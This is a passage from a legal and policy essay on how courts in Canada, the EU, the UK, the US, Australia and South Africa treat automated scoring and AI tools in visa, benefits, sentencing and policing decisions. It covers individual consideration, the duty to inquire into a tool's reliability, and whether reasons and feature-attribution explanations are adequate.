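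The Canadian design seems better because an officer who opens a complex file doesn't start with a warning about the applicant. But it may give some people a lasting advantage. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) includes, as an example of routine applicants, certain people whom Canada approved in the past ten years. Each approval can therefore make the next one easier, while a first-time visitor with an equally good case has to wait for a full review.

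The wedding guest would find this hard to challenge in court. The software would not have refused her or advised anyone to, and an officer would have examined her file. Her complaint would be that other people got an easier route for no good reason, and she would need data on thousands of applications to prove it. Administrative Law Matters identified no Canadian case in which an official's reasons themselves revealed a use of AI that cast doubt on the decision.

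### Europe requires a human check

The European Union's Court of Justice has demanded more from governments that sort people by computer. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing an EU directive on airline passenger data. The directive makes airlines send the data to a special unit in each country. The units' computers compare it with databases and with criteria set in advance, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

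The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. A person must individually review every automated match, and the authorities may not make a decision that harms someone based on the match alone. If the reviewer disagrees with the match, the reviewer's conclusion should prevail. Governments must give reviewers clear criteria for checking matches, and the units must keep documents that show whether the reviews were lawful. This strictness was justified because human review in 2018 and 2019 had found that the computers were wrong about at least five out of six people they identified.

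The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. One of its concerns was that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger. The ban also makes it harder for a feedback loop to develop unnoticed, though staff could still create one by updating the criteria from biased refusal records.

In the Canadian cases, the applicant had to show that the software had affected the decision. The EU court instead required governments to have safeguards in place before sorting anyone and to document the human reviews. The Canadian department, by contrast, was deleting Chinook's working notes every day.

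The ruling does not automatically apply to visas. The directive covered huge numbers of air passengers whom nobody suspected of anything, and the court based its conditions on the EU's fundamental rights to privacy and data protection. The duty of individual review also covers only the people the computer picks out. In the British system, it would have protected applicants rated red, whom Bolt thought officers were already assessing individually, but it would not have required anyone to look more closely at those rated green.

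## What counts as individual consideration?

The EU court required a person to review each flagged airline passenger individually. A reviewer could do that by checking only that the passenger is the person in the database. Individual consideration requires more, because the decision-maker must attend to the facts and arguments particular to one person's case.

Failing to give individual consideration differs from fettering discretion. An officer who believes the agent's confession but thinks office policy requires a refusal has fettered the discretion. Another officer may be free to grant the visa but see only a summary that omits the confession, and so decide without the most important fact about the wedding guest. Telling officers that they may disagree with the software would cure the fettering, but it would not show them the confession.

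### How much of a hearing?

In the 1960s, New York City stopped people's welfare payments before giving them a proper hearing. Recipients could discuss the problem with a caseworker and send a written statement to a senior official, but could not appear in person until their payments had stopped. The city cut off Juan DeJesus for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he didn't use drugs.

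In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that due process required a hearing before welfare benefits were cut off, since people without money for food can't wait for a later one. Recipients had to be able to speak to the decision-maker and question the witnesses against them. Justice Brennan thought written statements were a poor substitute, because many recipients could not write well and could not adjust their argument on paper to what seemed to trouble the official. He also distrusted letting the caseworker present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient. A tool that scores an application and then summarises it for the officer creates a similar problem.

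The court required less in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. He had answered a questionnaire and disputed their provisional findings by letter, but he got no hearing before the payments stopped. The court held that he was not entitled to one. It weighed three factors:

- what the person stands to lose
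- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interests, including the cost of that safeguard

Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and the court thought doctors' reports were more reliable and easier to assess on paper than the evidence in disputes about a welfare recipient's conduct. Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

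An agency could apply the same balance to software summaries. Suppose a benefits office stops 10,000 payments a year, and an officer needs five extra minutes per case to read what the claimant actually sent. The reading would take about 830 hours a year, or roughly half a year's work for one person. If it prevents a mistake in 1% of cases, 100 people keep money they live on. A court would probably find the reading worthwhile, but an oral hearing in every case would be much harder to justify.

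But the *Mathews* court also said that procedures should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A summary tool that is accurate on average could pass this test even if it regularly left out letters like the agent's confession. Its errors would fall on people with unusual cases, who most need somebody to read the file.

### Facts that add up

An officer can also receive a fact and then leave it out of the reasoning. Jeyakannan Kanthasamy, a Tamil teenager from Sri Lanka, asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. Under official guidelines, officers were supposed to look for hardship that was "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate". The officer tested each of his circumstances separately against those words. She accepted a psychologist's diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder but discounted it because Kanthasamy had not shown that he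 had sought treatment or that he couldn't get it in Sri Lanka.

In *Kanthasamy v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada set the refusal aside. It held that officers must give real weight to "all the relevant facts and factors before them" and consider them together. The officer had fettered her discretion by treating the guideline's adjectives as legal thresholds. She had also accepted the diagnosis but failed to ask what deportation would do to someone with that condition.

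A scoring tool could easily repeat this error. Suppose it rates a young man's trauma, his risk of discrimination and his ties to Canada each at 5 out of 10, and reports a hardship only when a rating reaches 7. The officer sees "no significant hardship", although the three together might amount to severe hardship.

### A match in a crime database

Universities and US officials track foreign students in a system called SEVIS, and a student whose SEVIS record is ended for a breach of status is supposed to leave the country immediately. In spring 2025 ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, arranged for staff to run just under 1.3 million of these students' names in batches through a police database, the National Crime Information Center (NCIC). The database also includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never convicted.

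In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, told Judge Ana Reyes that a search had produced over 16,000 hits. Staff then checked whether each hit referred to the right student and sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department. The department revoked more than 3,000 valid visas.

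The emails about one batch show how fast the final step was. Watson sent the State Department 735 names late on 1 April. At 3.35 the next afternoon, the department replied with two lists. It asked how to prioritise revoking the visas of students on one list. Those on the other had no valid visa to revoke, so it asked Homeland Security to terminate their SEVIS records. Fifteen minutes later, a Homeland Security official ordered the termination of the records of everyone on both lists, which works out at just over a second per student.

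Watson said his staff had already done a "case-by-case review". Between 10 and 20 employees, with help from contractors, had spent two to three weeks on the search and sorted the hits by charge and outcome. So the fifteen minutes were not the only time spent on these students. But according to the American Institute of Physics's *Visa and immigration policy*, it is unclear whether this review spared anyone.

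Judge Jeffrey White, who heard similar cases in California, concluded that "the only individualized assessment made" was whether the person in the police database was the student in SEVIS. His order, quoted in Reason's *Trump's Mass Cancellation of Student Visas Illustrates the Lawlessness of His Immigration*, attributes the fifteen minutes to the State Department rather than Homeland Security.

The identity check seems to have worked well, since a later quality review found only 23 false matches. It established that officials had the right Akshar Patel, but not that he had done anything to end his right to study. According to a restraining order in *Patel v. Lyons*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, police had arrested him for reckless driving in November 2018, and the charge was dismissed three months later. His lawyers said he had told the government about the arrest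 at least twice, and the government had let him stay.

Even the legal reason for ending Patel's record, "failure to maintain status", came from a drop-down menu. The government's lawyer admitted that it was not necessarily the right choice. His or her best guess was that someone had picked it because it was the only option with a box for typing in the crime-database result. If so, someone chose the legal ground for telling a student to leave the country because of how a form was laid out.

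### What the judges decided

Reyes ruled for Patel on 27 February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Patel v. Lyons*. She found the termination arbitrary and capricious, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. court rebukes ICE for unlawful revocation of Indian student's status*.

Three weeks later, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia followed that decision in *Bushireddy v. Lyons*. A government witness in the case had estimated that officials made about 5,500 terminations between January and early May 2025, compared with about six in all of 2024. One of the terminations affected Mansi Bushireddy, a computer science graduate whom police had arrested for shoplifting in 2023. The charge was dropped after she completed a course and community service, and her entry in the government's spreadsheet included the word "DISMISSED."

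Under the regulations, a student loses status if convicted of a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Bushireddy had no conviction, and the alleged offence was not violent and did not carry such a sentence. ICE relied on no other ground in the rules. Judge Sooknanan held that ICE's decision was arbitrary and capricious and barred the agency from terminating Bushireddy's record for any reason outside the statute and regulations. She did not rule on whether due process entitled Bushireddy to a chance to respond before ICE acted.

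The *Bushireddy* holding therefore stops short of requiring individual consideration. If an officer had spent an hour on her file and then ended her status over the dismissed charge, she should still have won, because the law provided no such ground. The lack of attention matters more for explaining how such a basic mistake got through thousands of times. White's preliminary order came closer to requiring individual consideration. He found that the students would probably win because an identity check could not supply a "rational connection" between the facts and the decision to end their status.

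In July 2026, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for another student in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026). Officials had matched Manoj Mashatti to a drunk-driving arrest and went ahead without knowing how the case had ended, whereas Bushireddy's outcome was on the spreadsheet and made no difference. That June, a South Dakota court had also ruled for a researcher whose drunk-driving charge had been dismissed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026).

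ICE had restored the students' records by then and argued that nothing remained to decide. The judges disagreed, partly because the system permanently keeps a history of each termination. White's injunction, as modified in November 2025, also stops the government from undoing the restorations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. On the separate question of visas, Sooknanan wrote that no court could review the State Department's revocations, but two days later a judge in Boston held that courts could, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026).

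A database search, not AI, found the names, and people made the choices that followed. The cases are instructive for AI because even perfect matching would have removed only the 23 false matches and left thousands of students with terminated records. An agency can truthfully say that a human verified every output of its tool even if its staff checked only that the tool had found the right person.

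The errors were also unusually easy for a judge to see because the entry contained the word "DISMISSED". If a model had converted the same entry into a risk score of 82, the dismissal might not have appeared in anything the official or the court looked at.

### An average in place of a payslip

From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme used annual income figures from the tax office to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It invited them to explain any difference between the tax figures and what they had reported. If they didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the scheme divided their annual income evenly across the period of work, which could be the whole year. But the law set most of these benefits according to what a person earned in each fortnight, which the average didn't show.

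Suppose someone works for half the year, earning A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, and then spends 13 fortnights unemployed on benefits. She reports everything honestly.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | Nothing |
| What averaging assigns | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each |

The software now treats her as having hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and stops completely once earnings reach A$1,000, she appears to owe A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

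Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. People who need unemployment benefits for part of a year are especially unlikely to have such steady earnings, so averaging was least reliable for the people it was used to check.

In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded that averaged income alone could not support the debt it had demanded from Deanna Amato. In the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

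The scheme started from an unsupported debt and made the person disprove it. Its defenders could say that giving people a chance to correct the debt was individual consideration on request. But a casual worker who had lost her payslips from a restaurant that closed four years earlier had no practical way to show her real earnings. An agency can ask people for evidence, but an average doesn't prove what someone earned just because they don't reply.

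### Every deposit counts as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays a small monthly sum to adults with almost no income. People had to apply online, and automated checks compared their details with government databases and screened their bank accounts for incoming money. Someone who received more than R624 in a month could lose that month's grant.

If a man's sister sends him R700 to buy medicine for their mother, the bank check accurately records R700 coming in. But he has no income in the ordinary sense, and he can't spend the money on food. An official who asked him about the deposit would quickly learn this.

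The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations. They argued that the databases were often out of date, that the definition of income was too wide, and that the appeal process did not let people correct the results with new evidence. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed and held that the regulations unlawfully excluded people who needed the grant. The government applied for leave to appeal. Under South African law this normally suspends a court's order, so the ruling did not by itself end the automated refusals.

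### A risk score in sentencing

The students, the Australians and the South Africans all suffered because a check decided the outcome. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court considered a risk score that was only one of several influences on a sentence.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge received a report that included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal history and an interview. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence, and that a score based on other people's behaviour could not give him one. He also objected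 that he could not check how the company had calculated the score.

The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the score alongside other evidence but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required COMPAS scores to come with a written warning to judges that, among other things, the tool can identify "groups of high-risk offenders—not a particular high-risk individual".

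"Determinative" is hard to define here. A score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and in those cases it is decisive. Suppose a judge would give four years on the other evidence and gives six after reading the score. The judge considered many factors, but the score determined the last two years. Loomis lost partly because his sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, which a defendant cannot easily disprove.

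The *Loomis* rule is more useful when read as requiring that something about the person other than the score be able to change the outcome. If Loomis had shown that an old conviction in his file belonged to someone else, the judge could have taken that into account whatever the score was. The foreign students had no such opportunity, and neither did the humanities scholars whose grants ended after a one-line question to ChatGPT.

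### Does anyone really judge individuals?

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer would have found Loomis's complaint confused. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argued that all judgment generalises, including the kind people call individual. A court that believes an eyewitness relies on the generalisation that people who stood close, in good light, and had no reason to lie are usually right. An officer who trusts the wedding guest's new bank statements does so because statements sent directly by a bank are usually genuine. On this account, an officer who sets aside the score has only replaced a statistical generalisation with an informal one, which may well be less accurate.

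Reuben Binns, a researcher on algorithms and regulation, defended the ideal of individual justice in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). Individual justice requires officials to decide each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A predictive model can't do this because it works by generalising from earlier cases. Binns therefore saw individual justice as a reason to involve human judgment even if humans are no more accurate than the model. Binns recognised that individual justice can conflict with other aims, such as treating similar people consistently.

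Schauer seems right that people rely on generalisations when they judge individual cases. Nobody could assess the agent's confession without some general beliefs about agents, forgeries and people who admit to wrongdoing. If individual consideration meant judging without any generalisation, no official would ever have given it.

But the cases don't require that. Kanthasamy's officer had to consider his diagnosis along with everything else, and she would have needed general knowledge about trauma to do so. The courts protect a person's ability to introduce a fact that the designers of the rule or tool left out, and to have someone decide whether it matters. The hotel plan that the officer missed in *Khosravi* was one example. A risk score with fixed inputs can't take account of such a fact, however good its statistics are.

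The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of this. A formula correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema nearly every Friday. When someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg, it makes sense to ignore the formula, although the reason for doing so is itself a generalisation, that people with broken legs tend to stay at home. The agent's confession plays the same role in the wedding guest's case as the broken leg does in the professor's.

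Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) found that formulas usually did at least as well as expert judgment, and Meehl worried that experts would see exceptions everywhere. An officer who makes an exception for every sympathetic applicant will be less consistent than the software and possibly less fair. This is a strong argument for limiting how often officials depart from a good score, but it doesn't justify a system in which they never learn about exceptional facts that the score leaves out.

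Even Schauer's defence of generalisation does not justify Robodebt or the student terminations, because it requires a generalisation to be reasonably sound for its purpose. Robodebt assumed steady earnings, which was a poor assumption for people who had been unemployed for part of the year, and an entry in a police database was a poor guide to whether a student had broken the conditions for staying.

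A language model is a harder case for Binns than older software because it can read the confession, notice that it explains the earlier refusal and recommend granting the visa. The objection that the software has no field for the letter no longer applies, and the model may read more carefully than an officer with three minutes per file. But the statute gave the decision to the officer. Under the cases on delegation, a subordinate's careful reading counts only if the material facts reach the person who decides, so it is not enough that those facts influenced the result.

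## What must an agency learn about a tool before relying on it?

An officer who has read the agent's confession still has to decide how much weight to give the score of 82. That depends on what the score predicts and how often it is wrong. The wedding guest's file contains neither fact, so somebody in the visa office has to find out. English law imposes a general duty to make inquiries before deciding, but two leading cases about untested tools were decided on narrower, stricter statutory duties.

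### The duty to inquire

In the 1970s the council in Tameside had an approved plan to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to choose pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

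The minister lost in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976). Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. As Huq explains, the question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

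A score can easily lead an officer to answer the wrong question. Suppose the officer has to decide whether an applicant is a genuine visitor, and the software gives her a score of 82. If the software learned from past refusals, that score measures how closely she resembles people whom officers refused. The agency can't know whether people with high scores are less likely to be genuine visitors until it compares the scores with evidence other than past refusals, such as records of who overstayed.

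An officer with three minutes per file can't test the tool, so the agency has to test it once for everyone. It also has to tell its officers what it found, because a test report in a procurement folder doesn't help an officer who doesn't know it exists.

### How much inquiry is enough?

The duty has a low minimum. After archaeologists found Richard III's skeleton in Leicester, a group representing descendants of his relatives wanted the Justice Secretary to consult widely and then reconsider the plan to rebury him there. Three High Court judges rejected the claim in *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014).

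According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Richard III* (2014), the judges said that an authority need only take reasonable steps to inform itself, and that it chooses those steps. A court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, not just because more inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information must therefore be so important that the decision is irrational without it. The minister already knew the arguments for Leicester and York, and that the king had no close living relatives. The group's leading member was a 16th-generation great-nephew. The judges thought a consultation would have told the minister nothing significant.

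A visa office that checked its tool against last year's applications would probably pass this test, even if a statistician wanted a larger sample. An office that bought the tool after a sales demonstration and never checked it would be much less likely to pass. Many offices are likely to fall somewhere between, with a supplier's report that gives little more than one overall accuracy figure.

### Does AI need a stricter test?

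Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the *Tameside* duty covers the tool as well as the facts of the case. The authority should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. How thorough these inquiries must be depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output.

Huq contrasts this with the view of Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* (10th edition, 2025) argues for a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the ordinary *Wednesbury* test of unreasonableness is enough, and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the ordinary test can already do this, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more important it is to know whether the recommendation is reliable,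 and the less rational it is to proceed without knowing.

Huq and Craig would both expect an authority to learn more about an influential tool, but they disagree about how much freedom it should have to decide that it has learned enough. Suppose a supplier reports that its tool is 86% accurate, with no breakdown, and the authority accepts this. Under Huq's approach, the authority should win if some reasonable managers would have done the same. Under Craig's, a judge could examine the choice more closely and might find it inadequate, especially if the tool helped decide whom to detain.

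Huq's approach is easier for a judge to adopt because it does not change the legal test. But a court's view of what a reasonable authority would do may depend partly on what authorities usually do. If most of them buy tools without testing them, it is hard to call any one of them irrational for doing so. Craig's concern therefore seems justified where a mistake can deprive people of their liberty or the money they live on. The statutory cases also suggest that judges can require better testing without making the decision themselves.

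### Facial recognition in South Wales

In December 2017 and March 2018, South Wales Police used live facial recognition in Cardiff. Software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches. Mr Bridges challenged this, and in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) the Court of Appeal ruled for him on several grounds, including that the police had not properly considered whether the software might be biased by race or sex.

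The legal source was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to "have due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty concerns process, so Bridges did not have to prove that the software discriminated. There was no evidence that it did, and for that reason the lower court had seen "an air of unreality" about the complaint. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking information they ought to have.

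The police pointed out that two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on an alert. The court held that this did not satisfy the duty. People also make mistakes when identifying strangers, and in any case the police could not tell from a human check on each match whether the software was biased.

A police officer had also reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. About 98% of the people in each group were "white north European", and he concluded that he had seen no bias. But he had no figures for people who walked past without triggering an alert, and nobody can work out an error rate without those figures.

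His percentages imply about 205 false alerts for white north Europeans and 3 for everyone else. Suppose the cameras scanned 50,000 white north Europeans. The other group's error rate then depends entirely on its size:

| | People scanned | False alerts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White north Europeans | 50,000 | 205 | 0.4% |
| Everyone else, if few passed | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Everyone else, if many passed | 2,500 | 3 | 0.1% |

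The officer's review would have looked the same whether the software was three times as likely to misidentify people from other groups or much less likely. The police could not recover the missing numbers because they deleted the other faces almost immediately to protect privacy. The court accepted this but said the software still needed testing for bias. The police might have done that on volunteers, for example.

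The manufacturer, NEC, said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but kept the details confidential. The court thought the secrecy might be understandable, but the police could not delegate their equality duty to a supplier. Running only a trial did not excuse them, and the judges said that a trial, if anything, makes it more important to gather this information.

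This puts a heavy burden on buyers. Williams doubts that authorities can realistically demand training data in their contracts, and suggests that a regulator inspect the data in confidence and certify systems that pass. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that AI developers can too easily pass liability to organisations that use their systems but are often badly placed to spot the risks. The objection is reasonable, but a police force can at least refuse to use software that its supplier won't let anyone test.

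### Risk scores for Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Canadian prison service used psychological and statistical tools to assess whether prisoners were psychopaths or likely to reoffend. The results influenced Ewert's security level, decisions on his requests for temporary leave and the service's advice on parole. He challenged five of these tools because researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people.

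In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner who had challenged the prison service's use of certain risk assessment tools. The majority relied on section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on whether they did. It had studied some other tools for this problem and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

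Ewert's expert thought cultural differences probably affected the results, but could not say whether the effect was trivial or serious. The appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results. The Supreme Court held that he did not have to show this, only that the service had not taken reasonable steps to check.

The government argued that section 24(1) required only accurate record-keeping, and two dissenting judges agreed. On their view, the service complied if it correctly recorded the tool's score. The government also defended the tools as more objective than a psychologist's impression. The majority thought this was all the more reason to check them, since their value depended on scientific validation.

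The majority held that to keep using the tools, the service had to research how well they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used them or stop. But Ewert lost his constitutional claims, partly because he had no evidence that the tools exaggerated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The service had not done the research that might have provided this evidence. The court declared only that the service had broken the law. According to *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), a summary by the court's staff, Ewert would have to bring a separate challenge to any decision about him.

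Neither ruling would have been likely under *Tameside*. If the lower court judges in *Bridges* saw no real issue, it would have been hard to say that no reasonable police force could have been satisfied.

The statutes are stricter than *Tameside* but cover less. Section 149 protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race and sex, and section 24(1) applies to offenders. People with one old refusal are not a protected group, so if the visa tool works badly for them, the wedding guest would probably have to rely on *Tameside*.

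### When a statistic stands in for a reason

An agency that relies on an accurate tool may still break the rule against irrelevant considerations. The judgment in *Wednesbury* gave the example of an authority that relies on a person's red hair.

Machine learning makes this rule harder to apply because it relies on proxies, which are factors that go with an outcome whether or not they help cause it. Williams gives the example of a marketing company that found HP Sauce to be the top brand among Brexit supporters. Suppose, implausibly, that the law let an authority consider how people had voted in the referendum. Software might predict this well from their shopping. Williams thinks it would still seem wrong to treat buying the sauce as a relevant consideration, but notes that the software might outperform a human official.

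Sales proposes that courts check whether the official considered both whether each input has an "explainable and ultimately justifiable link" to the purpose of the decision and how uncertain any causal connection is. Requiring proof that a factor causes the outcome would be too strict, since officials rarely have such proof for the reasons they rely on themselves.

By that standard, the guest's earlier refusal is relevant because it involved a false document. The time she submitted her form is irrelevant, even if people who applied at night did badly last year. They may have been working long shifts, in which case the software is partly measuring their jobs. Deleting a forbidden factor such as ethnicity doesn't solve the problem either if the software can infer it from an address.

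The official normally decides how much weight to give a relevant factor. So the guest could not easily use this rule to attack a formula that adds 40 points for an old refusal, although she could still argue that officers applied the formula too rigidly. The office also has to know which factors the tool uses before it can exclude irrelevant ones. Williams argues that public authorities should make the policy choices about relevant factors, not leave them to the company that builds the system.

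### What the file should contain

Some legislation and government directives require formal impact assessments. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to say precisely what the prison service had to do beyond the research, but the cases suggest what a visa office should be able to produce if somebody challenges its score.

The file should start with the tool's purpose, stating what the score predicts and which decisions officers may use it for. Sales warns that using an output for a decision it was not meant to support may count as taking an irrelevant consideration into account. This could happen if officers treated a score designed to sort the queue as a reason to refuse.

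The agency should describe the people the tool was tested on and how they differ from current applicants. A test on business travellers from three countries shows little about how well a visa tool works for wedding guests from a fourth. The agency also needs results from live use, because officers may enter data less carefully than researchers do.

An agency needs more detail about a tool's errors than a single accuracy figure provides. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are ineligible, and the tool flags 200 people, including 80 of those 100. It is right about 860 people, so the supplier can truthfully call it 86% accurate. But 120 of the 200 people it flagged are eligible, and a tool that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate.

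The error rate may be higher for some groups. Suppose 50 of the 900 genuine visitors have an old refusal, and the tool flags 45 of them. It wrongly flags 90% of that group, compared with about 9% of the other genuine visitors (75 of 850). An officer who knew this would treat the wedding guest's 82 with much more caution. The office should therefore check error rates for groups that its tool is likely to misclassify, as well as for those that equality law protects.

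The office should also record the tool's known failures in the file, in words officers can use. "The score does not reflect letters explaining an earlier refusal" is more helpful than a table of statistics. For a tool that writes summaries, the office should record the kinds of material facts it tends to omit.

Finally, the file should include a date for retesting. NEC released a new version of its facial recognition algorithm about once a year, and the equality duty continues for as long as an authority uses the software. The office should test each new version before officers rely on it, and retest even unchanged software by a set date, because the applicants may change. If the supplier can update the model remotely, the contract should require advance notice. Otherwise, the office may not know that its test results are for a version it no longer uses.

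## What must the reasons show?

The wedding guest will see the refusal letter, but she will probably never see the visa office's file on its tool. A judge who reviews the refusal will start with the same letter. Legal systems differ in how much the letter has to explain.

### Who has to give reasons?

Mavis Baker, a Jamaican domestic worker with four Canadian-born children, asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. The refusal letter gave no reasons. When her lawyer asked for them, the department sent the notes that a junior officer had written for the senior officer who decided. The junior officer had written the number of her children in capital letters and predicted that she would be a strain on the welfare system.

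In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness required written reasons for a decision this important to Mavis Baker, and it accepted the junior officer's notes as those reasons. It then quashed the refusal of her application because the notes gave an impression of bias and paid too little attention to her children's interests. Baker won largely because the notes were candid, and drafting software would probably have removed that candor by turning them into a polite letter.

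In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada put reasons at the centre of judicial review. A court must examine the decision the official made, including the official's justification for it. caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review* quotes the key sentence, that "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". Where the law requires reasons, those reasons must justify the decision. Reasons that only repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and announce a conclusion rarely do so. The Court also expected officials to respond to a person's central arguments, since reasons are the main way officials show that they listened.

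English law has no general duty to give reasons, but it has many specific ones, some imposed by statute and others added by judges for the sake of fairness. In *Doody* (1993), four men serving life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had set the minimum time they had to spend in prison. The House of Lords held that he had to tell them the substance of the judges' recommendations, and his reasons if he had departed from them. Lord Mustill pointed out that a prisoner who knew only the number of years could not tell whether the decision contained an error that a court could correct.

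American courts require an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" (*State Farm*, 1983). In that case, a federal agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency thought the rule would save few lives because manufacturers planned to meet it with automatic belts that drivers could easily detach. The US Supreme Court held this reasoning inadequate because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags.

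The reasons also have to be the ones the agency acted on. In *Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its shares while it was being reorganised, and the financial regulator refused to let them profit, relying on earlier court rulings about managers' duties. The Supreme Court thought those rulings didn't support the refusal. The regulator also defended its order in court as a product of its own expertise, but the judges would not uphold it on a ground the regulator had not used when making it. The regulator reconsidered, reached the same result on the new ground, and won in 1947. English courts are similarly wary of officials who rewrite their reasons after a claim has begun.

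In EU law, the duty to give reasons is part of the right to good administration. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, argue that when an authority relies on AI, its reasons should detail the information and data it used, because otherwise no human can review the decision.

### Three things called an explanation

When a supplier promises that its tool can explain its results, it may not mean what these courts mean. The word has at least three uses:

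- An official's reasons state why the official granted or refused the application.
- An account of the tool describes how the software got from its inputs to its output.
- A language model can produce text that sounds like reasons, whether or not anything in the text affected the result.

The visa office could describe exactly how its software calculated the wedding guest's score of 82 even if no officer had a reason to refuse her. An officer could also have good reasons for a decision without knowing how the software works.

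One common way to describe a tool's calculation is feature attribution, which divides a score among the facts that produced it. The guest's might look like this:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Average applicant | 30 |
| Refusal four years ago | +40 |
| Little previous travel | +13 |
| No children | +4 |
| Steady job | −5 |
| Her score | 82 |

A counterfactual explanation, like the one suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result. Without the old refusal, she would have scored 42 and stayed out of the slow queue. With more previous travel, she would have scored 69, also below the cut-off of 70. Both statements are true, so an office that preferred not to discuss the old refusal could tell her only about travel.

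The table can also mislead because factors often interact. Suppose an old refusal adds 30 points on its own and little travel adds 3, but together they add 53. The extra 20 points belong to neither factor alone. Shapley values, a popular method, average each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could be added. The refusal adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, an average of 40. Travel averages 13, so the table looks the same. But removing the refusal would now cut her score by 50 points, to 32, while an officer relying on the table would subtract only 40.

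These accounts could help someone in the position of the prisoners in *Doody*. The guest would learn that the old refusal largely determined her score, and she could object if the refusal was someone else's.

These reasons don't satisfy *State Farm*, because a table showing that an old refusal adds 40 points does not explain why that refusal bears on whether the applicant will go home after the wedding. They also fail under *Vavilov*, because the table does not address her central argument, which is the agent's confession.

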